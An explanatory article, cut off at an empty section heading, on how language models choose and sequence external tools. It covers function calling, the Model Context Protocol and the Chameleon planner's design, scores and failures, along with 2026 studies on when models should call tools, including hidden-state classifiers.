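# How language models choose and combine external tools, and what tool access means for oversight

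## What a tool call is and what a planner does

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. By itself, it can write about checking today's exchange rate, opening a file or sending an email, but it cannot do any of these things. Developers therefore give it tools, which are programs outside the model that run at its request, such as a search engine, a calculator or an image captioner. A tool call, also called a function call, is one request to run one tool with stated inputs, which programmers call arguments. A model acts as a planner when it chooses which tools to use, in what order and with what inputs. The sequence of calls it chooses for one question is its plan.

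### How text becomes action

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, and the model decides when and how to call them. The model only produces a structured request; other code runs the operation and returns the result to the model. This code is part of the scaffold, the ordinary program around a model that supplies its instructions and tools.

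A model only requests a tool call, and conventional software carries it out. Everything the model does to the outside world therefore passes through that software, which can inspect, refuse or log each request. This division also means that the planner has no access to a tool's code and works only from the tool's written description and the results it returns.

### One question, two tool calls

Suppose a traveller asks how much three nights in a hotel cost in euros at today's exchange rate, if the price is 340 dollars a night, and the scaffold provides a web search and a calculator.

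Before the model reads the question, its context (all the text it can see when it produces its next output) already contains a description of each tool. A tool description consists of a name, an explanatory text and a list of arguments with their types. For the calculator, the name might be `calculator`, the text might explain that the tool evaluates an arithmetic expression, and the only argument would be `expression`, a string of characters. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the template, which starts with a line telling the model that it has access to a set of tools, followed by formatting instructions, the tool descriptions and the developer's own instructions. According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, OpenAI puts the descriptions in the system message (the standing instructions at the top of the context), in a syntax it has trained the model on. The descriptions take up space in the context,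 and OpenAI bills for them as input, whether or not the model ever calls the tool.

Next the model produces its first output. Today's exchange rate cannot be in its training data, so instead of an answer it writes a request, roughly like this:

`{"name": "web_search", "arguments": {"query": "US dollar to euro exchange rate today"}}`

This is still only text, formatted so that a program can read it reliably. The scaffold picks out the name and the argument, runs the search and gets back results that give a rate of, say, 0.86 euros to the dollar.

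The scaffold then sends the model a second request, which contains the descriptions, the question, the model's tool call and the search result. An identifier links the result to the call that produced it. In Anthropic's format, the result goes in a message with the user role, inside a block labeled as a tool result. The model now has the rate in its context and produces another tool call, this time to the calculator with the expression `3 * 340 * 0.86`. The scaffold runs it and returns 877.2. On the third pass, the model produces no tool call and writes that the stay costs about 877 euros. The loop ends there because the scaffold continues only while the model's output contains tool calls.

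The record of the calls in one run, in order and with their arguments, is the trace. Here it has two entries.

A model can also request several tools at once when none of them needs another's result, and some planners write a short program that makes the calls. Tools may run outside the developer's application. Anthropic, for example, runs its web search on its own servers, so the model may search several times, reading results in between, before the application receives anything. The checkpoint between request and action still exists, but the provider controls it.

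### Five decisions

A planner faces five decisions in even this small example, and it can get each of them wrong separately.

By default, the model decides at each turn whether to use a tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* states that Claude calls a tool when the request matches the tool's description and the answer is not already in the context, and that it responds directly for stable knowledge or creative work. The hotel question plainly needs the search, but the multiplication is less clear, since a current model could do it without help. Developers can make calls more or less likely with a sentence in the instructions, and the programming interface has settings that force or forbid a call. Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, reject the forcing settings with an error, so developers have to rely on instructions to encourage a call.

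Someone must also decide which tools the planner should consider. This is easy with two tools, but the catalogue, the full set of tools available to a planner, can run to thousands, and their descriptions would crowd everything else out of the context. OpenAI's "soft suggestion" is to offer fewer than 20 tools at the start of a turn and let the model search for the rest. The developer therefore makes much of this decision, usually by narrowing the choice before the planner sees any tools.

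The planner must choose among the tools in view with little to go on besides their descriptions. Anthropic calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in tool performance. Its example of a poor description is a single sentence, "Gets the stock price for a ticker." The better version states which exchanges the tool covers, what currency it reports in and when to use it, and notes that it returns nothing else about the company. This advice comes from a vendor's experience and gives no measured effect, but the planner probably has no other way to know these things.

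Order matters whenever one tool needs another's output. In the example, the planner can't use the calculator until the search has returned a rate. Some planners fix the whole sequence in advance, while others, like this one, choose each step after seeing the previous result. Developers sometimes remove the choice. OpenAI, for example, advises merging two functions into one if the second always follows the first.

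The arguments come last, and mistakes in them are easy to miss because the call looks normal. Anthropic warns that if someone asks about the weather without naming a place, a model may fill in New York. Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely to notice the gap and ask. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when Claude's web search tool launched, Claude kept needlessly adding "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results until engineers improved the tool's description. OpenAI's interface has a strict mode that makes arguments match the declared format, but it doesn't catch a wrong city in the right format.

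A planner can make all five decisions well and still fail by misreading a tool's result. Anthropic lists this among the common errors, along with wrong tools, wrong parameters and too few calls. A right answer also doesn't prove that the plan was good. Several plans may be equally good, so Anthropic tells developers who test their tools not to insist on one expected sequence of calls.

### The Model Context Protocol

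Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 because, it said, every new data source needed its own custom connection to each AI application. MCP is an open standard by which programs called servers offer tools to AI applications. The Model Context Protocol website compares it to a USB-C port, which lets many devices use the same connector. An application requests a server's list of tools and receives their names, descriptions and argument formats. To run a tool, it sends the server the tool's name and arguments, for example `search` with the query "otters". In December 2025 Anthropic donated the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. By then ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025). The UK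 AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* describes MCP as the dominant standard of its kind and tracks the growth in MCP tools.

MCP standardises how tools are listed and run but leaves the choice of tool to the planner. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore describes tools as "model-controlled". It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call. A July 2026 change gave planners slightly more to do by removing sessions, so the protocol no longer links one call to the next (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that must keep track of a shopping basket, for example, now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model has to pass it back as an argument every time.

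### Three meanings of "consistent"

People who write about planners often praise or fault them for consistency, and they do not all mean the same thing.

Some call a plan consistent when an earlier step has produced whatever each tool needs. We can call this dependency consistency. *Chameleon* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in this sense when it describes a planner as inferring constraints from its instructions, such as the need to write a search query before running the search.

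A planner is invariant if it ignores features that should make no difference to its choices. If two search tools do the same job, for example, swapping their places in the list should not change how often the planner picks each one. Current models are not fully invariant. Anthropic found that its evaluation results shifted depending on whether the service's name came at the start or the end of a tool's name, and that the effect differed between models. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that servers list their tools in a fixed order so that applications can store and reuse the list. A fixed order would not correct a planner that favours tools near the top, and if anything would make the bias harder to notice, since the same tool would benefit every time.

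The remaining sense is repeatability, meaning that the planner makes the same choice when run again with the same question, tools and context. This isn't guaranteed, because models usually sample each word from a range of likely ones. Anthropic notes that an agent asked whether to bring an umbrella might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is.

A planner can easily have one of these properties without the others, so testing for one reveals very little about the rest. A planner that ran the calculator before the search on every run would be repeatable but always wrong. One that always took the first search engine in the list could be repeatable and respect every dependency, but still fail on invariance. A planner that chose at random, with equal probability, between two equivalent search engines would favour neither, but its traces would differ from run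 to run.

### Where tool calling came from

The idea of answering questions by combining specialised parts predates today's language models. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) built a system that answered questions about images by combining small, reusable neural networks. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", two modules located the red shapes and the circles, a third shifted attention to the area above the circles, a fourth found the overlap, and a fifth checked whether anything was there. A grammatical parser broke the sentence down and fixed rules turned its structure into a layout of modules, so no language model chose the parts. This made the plan predictable but discarded information. For example, "What is flying?" and "What are flying?" reduced to the same form, so the researchers needed a separate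 network to read the question and recover the difference. Lu and colleagues later called such parsers brittle.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to choose its own actions in a web browser by writing commands such as search, click, scroll and quote. The browsing program carried out valid commands and ignored any other text, though invalid commands still counted towards the limit on actions. GPT-3 could not use the command format without training, so the team trained it to imitate about 6,000 recorded demonstrations of people using the browser. Evaluators preferred the best version's answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. The team judged the risk of harmful side effects very low because the environment allowed only search queries and clicks on existing links, but said the burden of proving web access safe should grow as models became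 more capable.

*Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) needed far fewer examples, just a handful of demonstrations per tool. From these, the model learned largely by itself when to call a calculator, question-answering system, search engine, translator or calendar, and what arguments to pass.

Since those three systems, tool calling has become a standard feature of commercial models, and its format has changed. Anthropic's *Legacy tool use* documents an older version in which developers defined functions inside the prompt; the company now tells them to move to the structured format. The larger change since WebGPT is that a developer can describe an unfamiliar tool in a few sentences and expect the model to use it without demonstrations or retraining. But training on a specific tool still helps. Anthropic has trained Claude on published descriptions of tools for common operations,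 such as running shell commands or editing files, and reports that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom ones that do the same job.

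## How Chameleon plans a sequence of tools

Chameleon is an early system in which one language model plans the use of very different tools, from web search to image captioning. Its planner learns about the tools entirely from its prompt, whereas Toolformer learned its tools through training. Lu and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Microsoft Research released Chameleon in April 2023 and tested it with two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because it is simple enough to follow from start to finish, and because the team published its prompts and several of its failures.

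### Thirteen tools

Chameleon's inventory has 13 tools, which Lu and colleagues call modules. The planner is given only some of them, depending on the test. One test, ScienceQA, is a set of multiple-choice school science questions, many with pictures. Another, TabMWP, is a set of maths problems about tables such as price lists and timetables.

| Tool | What it does | What runs it | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
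| Knowledge Retrieval | Writes background facts for the question | Language model | Both |
| Query Generator | Writes a search query | Language model | ScienceQA |
| Bing Search | Returns the top three web results | Search engine | ScienceQA |
| Image Captioner | Describes a picture in a short caption | Vision model | ScienceQA |
| Text Detector | Finds the words in a picture and their positions | Vision model | ScienceQA |
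| Row Lookup | Cuts a table down to the relevant rows | Language model | TabMWP |
| Column Lookup | Cuts a table down to the relevant columns | Language model | TabMWP |
| Table Verbalizer | Describes a table in prose | Language model | TabMWP |
| Program Generator | Writes a Python program | Language model | TabMWP |
| Program Verifier | Checks the program for errors | Python | TabMWP |
| Program Executor | Runs the program | Python | TabMWP |
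| Solution Generator | Reasons step by step towards a solution | Language model | Both |
| Answer Generator | Extracts the short final answer | Fixed rules | Both |

Seven of these tools are further calls to a language model, each with its own prompt. In one of them, Knowledge Retrieval, the model writes down facts that might help. Despite its name, the tool looks nothing up, so the facts are only as reliable as what the model learned in training. Bing Search is the only tool that fetches anything from the web.

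### From question to plan

The planner's prompt contains an instruction, some solved examples, and a description of what each tool does and when to use it. For example, the planner should normally consider Text Detector when the question depends on text in a picture and the `has_image` field is true.

That field comes from the dataset, ScienceQA, which labels each question with its school grade, subject, topic and the skill it tests, such as "Identify how particle motion affects temperature and pressure". Ordinary users don't label their questions this way, so planning was easier here than it would be in practice.

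The planner replies with a list of tool names:

`["Text_Detector", "Knowledge_Retrieval", "Solution_Generator", "Answer_Generator"]`

Chameleon's planner only picks tools and puts them in order. It doesn't write their arguments, unlike the planner in the hotel example, which had to compose a search query and an arithmetic expression. Each tool takes what it needs from a shared store of information, and if a search needs a query, the Query Generator tool has to write it.

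Lu and colleagues express this in a few equations. The plan is

`p = P(x_0; M, G)`

where `P` is the planner, `x_0` is the original question with any table or picture, `M` is the inventory and `G` stands for the constraints on plans. The plan `p` is a sequence of tools `M_1, ..., M_T`. The scaffold runs them one by one, and the tool at step `t` produces the output

`y_t = M_t(x_(t-1); c_(t-1))`

Here `x_(t-1)` is the current version of the question, and `c_(t-1)` is the cache, which holds the information that earlier tools have added. The scaffold then updates both:

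`x_t = update_input(x_(t-1), y_t)`

`c_t = update_cache(c_(t-1), y_t)`

The output of the last tool, `y_T`, is the answer.

Some tools update the question by replacing part of it. In one TabMWP problem about when a bus leaves the train station, Row Lookup takes a timetable with six stops and returns only the row for the train station, which is the only row later tools receive. Other tools, such as Image Captioner, add new information to the cache and leave the question unchanged.

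The plan depends on `x_0` but not on any of the outputs `y_t`, so the planner finishes before any tool runs.

### The advertisement question

One ScienceQA question shows an advertisement for paper plates and asks whether it persuades mainly through pathos (emotion), ethos (character) or logos (reason). Slides by Lu and colleagues give the output of every tool in the four-tool plan above. The cache starts empty.

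| Step | Tool | Output | Cache after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text Detector | Five fragments with their positions: "Earthzy paper", "plates now", "carry the Sierra", "Club seal of", "approval" | The text of the advertisement |
| 2 | Knowledge Retrieval | Definitions of ethos, pathos and logos | The text and the definitions |
| 3 | Solution Generator | An argument that the Sierra Club's endorsement appeals to credibility, which is ethos | The text, the definitions and the argument |
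| 4 | Answer Generator | "ethos (character)" | The same, with the final answer |

The question itself never changes, because none of these tools replaces any part of it.

Text Detector is essential because the language model receives only text, and without this tool it would have no information about the advertisement except that it exists. Solution Generator has to run after Text Detector for the same reason. Knowledge Retrieval could probably have run first with the same result, because its definitions mention nothing from the advertisement. It may also have been unnecessary, since GPT-4 could presumably have told ethos from pathos without first writing down the definitions, and the correct answer doesn't show whether they were needed.

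### Ordering rules and default plans

Ordinary code checks each plan before it runs. On ScienceQA, the last two tools must be Solution Generator and Answer Generator. If they aren't, the code discards the plan and uses only those two. This default amounts to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step in writing and uses no outside tools.

A TabMWP plan must include Answer Generator, and Program Generator must come before Program Verifier and Program Executor. If a plan breaks either rule, the scaffold uses a default sequence that writes, verifies and runs a program, then extracts the answer. The default adds a verification step to program-of-thought prompting, in which a model answers by writing code for a computer to run.

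These rules enforce only a small part of the dependency consistency described in section 1. They guarantee that a program exists before anything runs it, but they don't require Query Generator to come before Bing Search, and they can't determine whether a question with a picture needs Text Detector.

Because of these defaults, final accuracy understates how often planning goes wrong. When the planner produces an invalid plan, Chameleon still gives a reasonable answer, often the one that the same model would have given without a planner. The code also overrides some valid choices. To save time, it runs Row Lookup only on tables with more than three rows and more than 18 cells, whatever the plan contains.

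### How much accuracy the tools added

The fairest comparisons keep the language model the same and change only the method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | ScienceQA | TabMWP |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chain of thought | 78.31 | 82.03 |
| ChatGPT, program of thought | – | 89.49 |
| Chameleon with ChatGPT | 79.93 | 93.28 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 83.99 | 90.81 |
| GPT-4, program of thought | – | 96.93 |
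| Chameleon with GPT-4 | 86.54 | 98.78 |

With GPT-4, Chameleon scored 2.55 points higher than chain of thought on ScienceQA and 1.85 points higher than program of thought on TabMWP. Lu and colleagues' headline gains were larger, at 11.37 and 17.0 points, because they compared Chameleon with the best published results that used prompting alone, which came from older models.

Most of Chameleon's gains over earlier results on ScienceQA and TabMWP came from using a better model, GPT-4. On ScienceQA, the earlier result was 75.17%, from GPT-3 with chain of thought. Replacing GPT-3 with GPT-4, without adding tools, raises the score to 83.99%, which accounts for 8.82 points of Chameleon's 11.37-point gain. On TabMWP, the earlier result was 81.8%, from OpenAI's code-writing model Codex on a sample of 1,000 questions. GPT-4 with program of thought scores about 15 points higher without Chameleon.

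Chameleon's smaller gains still matter. On TabMWP, where there was little room to improve, it cut GPT-4's error rate from 3.07% to 1.22%, a reduction of about 60%, and beat the human score of 90.22%. On ScienceQA, it scored below both humans (88.40%) and the best model trained specifically for the task (91.68%).

Chameleon's tools helped most where the language model lacked information. For ScienceQA questions with pictures, accuracy with GPT-4 rose from 71.49% to 77.64%. For questions with no accompanying text or picture, accuracy fell slightly, from 92.89% to 92.13%, which may be noise.

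The TabMWP results are better evidence that choosing a plan for each question is worthwhile. With GPT-4, program of thought was far better than chain of thought when the answer was a whole number (98.48% against 86.16%), but worse when it was a decimal (93.22% against 97.51%) and much worse on a small category of other text answers (68.57% against 89.52%). Chameleon, which could use either approach, scored 99.34%, 97.42% and 93.33% on the three types. It beat both fixed methods on whole numbers and text answers, and nearly matched chain of thought on decimals.

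### Switching tools off

Lu and colleagues also disabled individual tools to measure how much each contributed. Without Bing Search, accuracy on ScienceQA fell by 7.4 points. That drop is hard to reconcile with their report that ChatGPT included Bing Search in only 3% of its ScienceQA plans. Disabling a tool that runs on 3% of questions can change at most 3% of the answers, unless its absence also changes the rest of the plan. Perhaps the team calculated the drop on a different set of questions, or only on those whose plans used the tool.

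According to the project's own instructions for running the code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *187-chameleon-plug-and-play-compositional-reasoning-with-large-language-models*, leaving Bing out causes a "slight performance drop". That fits the 3% much better than the 7.4 points, which are poor evidence of what web search added across the whole benchmark.

According to the same instructions, the released code reads captions and detected text from stored files instead of running the two vision tools. Repeating the ScienceQA test with this code therefore shows how well the planner uses captions, but not how it responds when a live vision tool times out or fails.

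Lu and colleagues also examined how Chameleon did on 50 ScienceQA questions that ChatGPT had answered wrongly. Chameleon made fewer mistakes, but this was almost inevitable because ChatGPT had got every question in the set wrong. Random guessing, which scores 39.83% on the full test, would probably have got a fair number of the 50 right. The set also left out every question that ChatGPT got right and Chameleon got wrong. The analysis can suggest which kinds of mistake the tools repair, such as missing information about a picture, but the full test is a much better measure of their net benefit. Chameleon with ChatGPT gained 1.62 points on the full test.

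### ChatGPT and GPT-4 as planners

ChatGPT and GPT-4 planned differently when given the same prompt. On ScienceQA, ChatGPT called Knowledge Retrieval in 72% of queries and Bing Search in 3%, while GPT-4 called them in 81% and 11%. On TabMWP, ChatGPT used Row Lookup in 59% of queries but Column Lookup in 5%.

Lu and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's strong preferences for certain tools to the examples in the prompt. The example they print for ScienceQA includes Knowledge Retrieval but not web search, which fits this explanation. They describe GPT-4 as choosing tools more "objectively" and "rationally".

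The Chameleon paper's best evidence that GPT-4 plans rationally is that it always called Query Generator and Bing Search together, while ChatGPT did not. The validity rules don't require this pairing, so GPT-4 must have picked it up from the prompt. But it needn't have worked out that a search requires a query, because the descriptions of the two tools recommend them under the same condition, that the question involves domain-specific knowledge. A planner that followed the descriptions would use both or neither. The pairing shows that GPT-4 followed the prompt more closely than ChatGPT, which is useful in a planner but doesn't establish that it planned rationally.

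Call frequencies don't show whether a model needed the tools it called. If GPT-4 uses Knowledge Retrieval in 81% of queries and ChatGPT in 72%, GPT-4 may have recognised more questions that need background facts, or it may have made more unnecessary calls. To tell which, we would need to know whether each call changed the answer.

In one example that the Chameleon paper presents as a success, a web search contributed almost nothing to the correct answer. The question was whether the Eurasian lynx or the thorny devil, a desert lizard, has skin adapted to the cold, and it came with a picture of a polar bear. GPT-4 included the search in its plan, but the search returned text about polar bears. Solution Generator's output stated that the results mentioned neither animal and gave the lynx as the answer because it lives in colder places than a desert reptile.

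In Chameleon's standard configuration, the same model writes the plan, the background facts, the search queries and the solutions. Replacing ChatGPT with GPT-4 changes all of these at once, so the higher accuracy with GPT-4 doesn't show that GPT-4 planned better. The released code sets the model for each role separately, so it would be easy to measure the planner's effect by switching only that role to GPT-4 and keeping ChatGPT for the rest.

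In a later system from the same first author, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OctoTools*, measured the value of tools more directly. They started from a base set of tools `D_base`, added one tool `d` at a time, and calculated the change in accuracy on 100 validation questions:

`Δ_d = Acc(D_base ∪ {d}) − Acc(D_base)`

They kept a tool for a given task only if the change was positive. This tests whether having the tool available helps on average, but not whether any single call was a good choice. It also ignores tools that help only in combination.

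Lu and colleagues also call GPT-4's plans "more consistent", meaning that it used fewer different plans. GPT-4 produced 11 distinct plans on ScienceQA and 19 on TabMWP, while ChatGPT produced 14 and 28. This measure differs from the three meanings of consistency in section 1. A planner that gave every question the same plan, as chain of thought does, would score best on it. Fewer plans could reflect steadier judgement or less attention to the individual question. The count also doesn't show whether GPT-4 would choose the same plan for a question on a second run. Testing that would require repeated trials, though the team tried to suppress this kind of variation by setting the planner's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to zero.

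### When the plan was wrong

The appendix to the Chameleon paper includes six questions that the system got wrong with GPT-4. In some, the planner left out a tool. One question was whether "stretchy" or "yellow" matches the object in a picture. The planner chose Image Captioner but neither Text Detector nor Knowledge Retrieval. The caption described a colourful kite in the sky. Solution Generator then reasoned that kites don't stretch and that a colourful one includes yellow, so it picked "yellow" instead of the correct answer, "stretchy".

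An unnecessary tool can also cause errors. Another question gives a boy's financial record and asks how much money he had after buying a basketball. Row Lookup cut the record down to the basketball row, which listed a cost of $11.35 and available funds of $151.60. The previous row, which showed $162.95, would have made clear that $151.60 was already the balance after the purchase. Without that row, Solution Generator subtracted the cost a second time and answered $140.25. Because Row Lookup replaces the table instead of adding to the cache, no later tool could recover the missing row.

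Sometimes the plan was sensible but a tool failed. For a question about whether a table of number pairs is a function, Knowledge Retrieval produced the correct rule that each input must have only one output. The table paired 11 with both 10 and 1, so the answer was no. But Program Generator stored the pairs in a Python dictionary, which keeps only the last value for each input, so the program found no repeated inputs. Program Verifier approved the code, which ran without an error and gave the wrong answer.

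No available plan was likely to work for one question about a food web. Text Detector could read the names of the animals, but the inventory had no tool for following the arrows between them. Solution Generator made up a food chain that ended in the wrong species. Chameleon's design gives the planner no way to report that it lacks the right tool.

For a question about Death Valley, Chameleon searched the web, but its query was too general and the first result was a passage about what visitors enjoy there. A person would have searched again, but Chameleon's planner had already finished. The passage went to Solution Generator, which did not use it and gave a wrong answer.

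Lu and colleagues acknowledge that Chameleon writes the whole plan in one step and can't revise it as results come in. They also note that the descriptions of all the tools must fit in the context, which gets harder as the number of tools grows, and that they tested the system on only two benchmarks.

### Tests by other researchers

ScienceQA and TabMWP are weak tests of a planner, because GPT-4 could answer most of their questions without tools. *ToolQA* (Zhuang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test that makes tools necessary. Its 1,530 questions mostly concern data that a model is unlikely to have memorised, such as flight records and an invented personal diary. To answer whether a particular flight was cancelled or diverted, for example, a planner must load the right database, filter it by airport and date, and read off a value.

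Chameleon, running on ChatGPT, answered 10.6% of the easy questions and 1.9% of the hard ones, while ChatGPT without tools answered 5.6% and 2.0%. ReAct, a method in which the model chooses each call after reading the previous result, scored 36.8% and 8.2% with the same model. Zhuang and colleagues attribute Chameleon's low scores to its inability to use feedback, which they say often led it to choose impossible actions or leave out arguments. They didn't test the stronger version of Chameleon, which runs on GPT-4, because they had no access to that model.

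*TUMS* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a newer model, Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B. Chameleon scored 14.25% on the easy questions and 1.90% on the hard ones, while ReAct scored 46.63% and 10.92%. The stronger model improved ReAct's scores more than Chameleon's.

The lack of feedback probably explains much of this gap, but not all of it. On the school maths problems among the easy questions, Chameleon with Qwen scored 1%, while Qwen scored 50% by reasoning step by step without tools. These problems shouldn't require a planner to revise its plan halfway through. More likely, Chameleon adapted badly to the new tools, which need exact arguments that its original planner never had to write. On the diary questions, which depend mainly on retrieving the right text, Chameleon scored 42% and ReAct 40%.

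The *OctoTools* paper describes Chameleon as a static solution without refinement. In OctoTools, Lu and colleagues kept the initial plan but made it tentative. The planner picks each tool after the previous result has entered the context, and a separate model call writes the command that runs it. After every step, a verifier checks whether the question needs more work.

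## Deciding whether to use a tool at all

Before choosing a tool, a planner has to decide whether to use one at all. Chameleon could avoid outside tools by planning only its last two steps, and current models can answer directly. A planner makes a needless call when it runs a tool for something it would have got right without one, and it misses a call when it answers from memory although a tool would have helped.

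### Weighing gain against cost

Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, express the choice as an inequality. A call is worth making only if

`P(correct | tool) − P(correct | memory) > (λ / R) × (C_tool − C_memory)`

The left side is how much the tool raises the chance of a right answer. On the right, `C_tool` and `C_memory` are the money, time or computation each route uses, `R` is the reward for a right answer, and `λ` sets how heavily that use counts.

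Here is an example with invented numbers. A right answer is worth 100 cents and a search costs 5 cents more than answering from memory, so a search is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 5 percentage points. If a user asks when people first landed on the Moon, the model is right 99% of the time from memory and 98% with a search, because searches occasionally turn up something misleading. Searching therefore loses 6 cents on average. If the user asks when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas, the model is right 70% of the time from memory and 95% with a search, so searching gains 20 cents on average. If a search cost 30 cents, the model should answer the treaty question from memory too, even though it would be wrong 30% of the time.

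A planner has to estimate both probabilities before it sees the tool's result. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, distinguish need (whether the model falls short by itself) from utility (whether the tool would improve the answer). A tool can only improve an answer that falls short, and even then it may not help. The researchers asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Web search improved 44% of the descriptions that had been poor or middling without it, and made 32% of the good ones worse.

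GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, scored 0.85 for factual accuracy on the same task without search, 0.86 when it always searched and 0.85 when it decided for itself. Making the better choice for every question would have given 0.94. That target is too high, because it relies on comparing the two answers afterwards, and some of the difference between them is luck. Still, searching every time barely helped, so most of the possible benefit lay in choosing when to search.

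### How often models choose wrongly

A question that needs a tool for one model may not need it for another. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore had each model answer every question ten times without tools. If a model failed a question at least once, they counted a tool as necessary for that model on that question. They then offered the tool and watched what the model did.

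Across four small open models, the decision whether to use a tool was wrong on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. The main error varied by model and task. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B made needless calls on 38.2% of problems and missed needed calls on 3.5%, while Llama-3.2-3B made needless calls on 15.0% and missed needed ones on 39.0%. On factual questions, Qwen3-8B missed calls more often than it made needless ones. Making a model more or less inclined to use tools overall would reduce one type of error but increase the other.

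Under this strict definition of need, a model that is right nine times out of ten still counts as needing the tool, so some of the "missed" calls would not have changed the answer.

### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark in which only some tasks need a tool. It has 18 environments, each a family of tasks with its own simulated tools. Six test whether a calculation is too large for the model to do unaided, six test whether the model has learned a fact, and six test whether it can follow a procedure, such as running a program, without making a mistake. Three of the 18 have tasks with three steps, each depending on the one before.

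Every environment has three levels of difficulty. An easy factual task is to name the capital of France, while the hard ones are about entities the researchers made up, so no model could have learned the answers. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models averaged 69.4% on easy tasks, 54.4% on medium and 15.5% on hard.

When given tools but no advice on when to use them, the models made roughly 2,100 to 4,400 calls on the 2,250 unchained test tasks. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy ones. Making this many calls is wasteful only if each call has a downside, and the default prompt didn't indicate that it did.

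Sun and colleagues tried changing the instructions, and also tried making the model reason about whether it needed a tool before acting. The results for Qwen3-14B show the trade-off:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 93.7 | 2,211 |
| Use tools "only if necessary" | 93.5 | 2,175 |
| Tools are expensive, use sparingly | 77.3 | 1,020 |
| Reason first, no other advice | 92.0 | 1,589 |
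| Reason first, use sparingly | 85.5 | 1,034 |
| Classifier, standard setting | 92.4 | 1,227 |

Instructions to call tools "only if necessary" had almost no effect. Instructions to use tools sparingly removed more than half the calls, including many useful ones. On Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much per call removed on hard tasks as on easy ones. *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) likewise reports that stricter prompts and explicit reasoning change how often a model calls tools overall, without singling out the wrong calls.

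Reasoning before deciding whether to use a tool worked fairly well on Qwen3-14B but badly on the Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2% because it wrote that it would call a tool and then didn't produce a valid call. This formatting failure is weak evidence about whether the model could judge when it needed a tool.

The classifier in the last row uses the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes internally as it reads. Sun and colleagues recorded these numbers at the end of each question, before the model wrote anything. They labelled 900 training tasks by whether the model could solve them without tools, then fitted a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to estimate whether the task needs a tool. Given one test task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier gave the first a higher score 89% to 96% of the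 time, depending on the model.

The scaffold acts on the score by starting the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and the model continues from there. Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on average. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2.

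The method also cut searches on some established question-answering tests. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it reduced Qwen3-4B's searches from 670 to 297 and raised accuracy from 36.4% to 39.2%. Just telling the model that tool use was mandatory reduced searches to 312, with accuracy at 36.0%. That instruction can't have helped the model recognise when it didn't need tools, so most of the saving probably came from fewer repeated searches rather than better judgement.

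### What the model "knows"

The classifier in the When2Tool paper shows that a simple formula can predict from a model's hidden state whether a tool is needed. The paper's title makes a broader claim, that models already know when to call tools.

Part of that information may be about the question rather than the model's abilities. Very long numbers and unfamiliar names suggest that a task is hard. Sun and colleagues trained a second classifier only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. At a similar number of calls, it gave 82.2% accuracy against 84.8% for the original, so labels based on the model's own failures add only a little. They acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues. On When2Tool, the classifier for Qwen3-4B ranked a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 95% of the time. When they applied it without retraining to six sets of ordinary search questions, that figure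 fell to between 67% and 80%. Cheng and colleagues also found the need for a tool easier to detect for arithmetic problems, where difficulty is visible in the problem itself, than for factual questions.

Unlike the model, the classifier also had 900 examples labeled to show whether the model had failed. But examples alone don't explain its success. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the same 900 tasks, it made slightly more tool calls than before, 2,140 instead of 2,118.

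Even a clear signal that a tool is needed may not affect what the model does. Cheng and colleagues trained one classifier to predict need and another to predict whether the model would call a tool. At the point where the model produces its next word, the two classifiers relied on nearly unrelated patterns in the hidden state. Forcing Qwen3-8B to follow the need classifier reduced its wrong decisions from 41.6% to 9.4% on arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions, so the signal is usable at least sometimes. In *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a Tamil language model, a similar signal separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, but steering the model with it raised the number of usable replies only from 91 to 93 out of 159.

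There is less evidence that models carry information about whether a tool call would help. Wu and colleagues could predict from hidden states whether a model needed help, but not reliably whether a call would provide it. Whether a call helps depends on what the tool will return, which the model hasn't seen.

### Why models overuse tools

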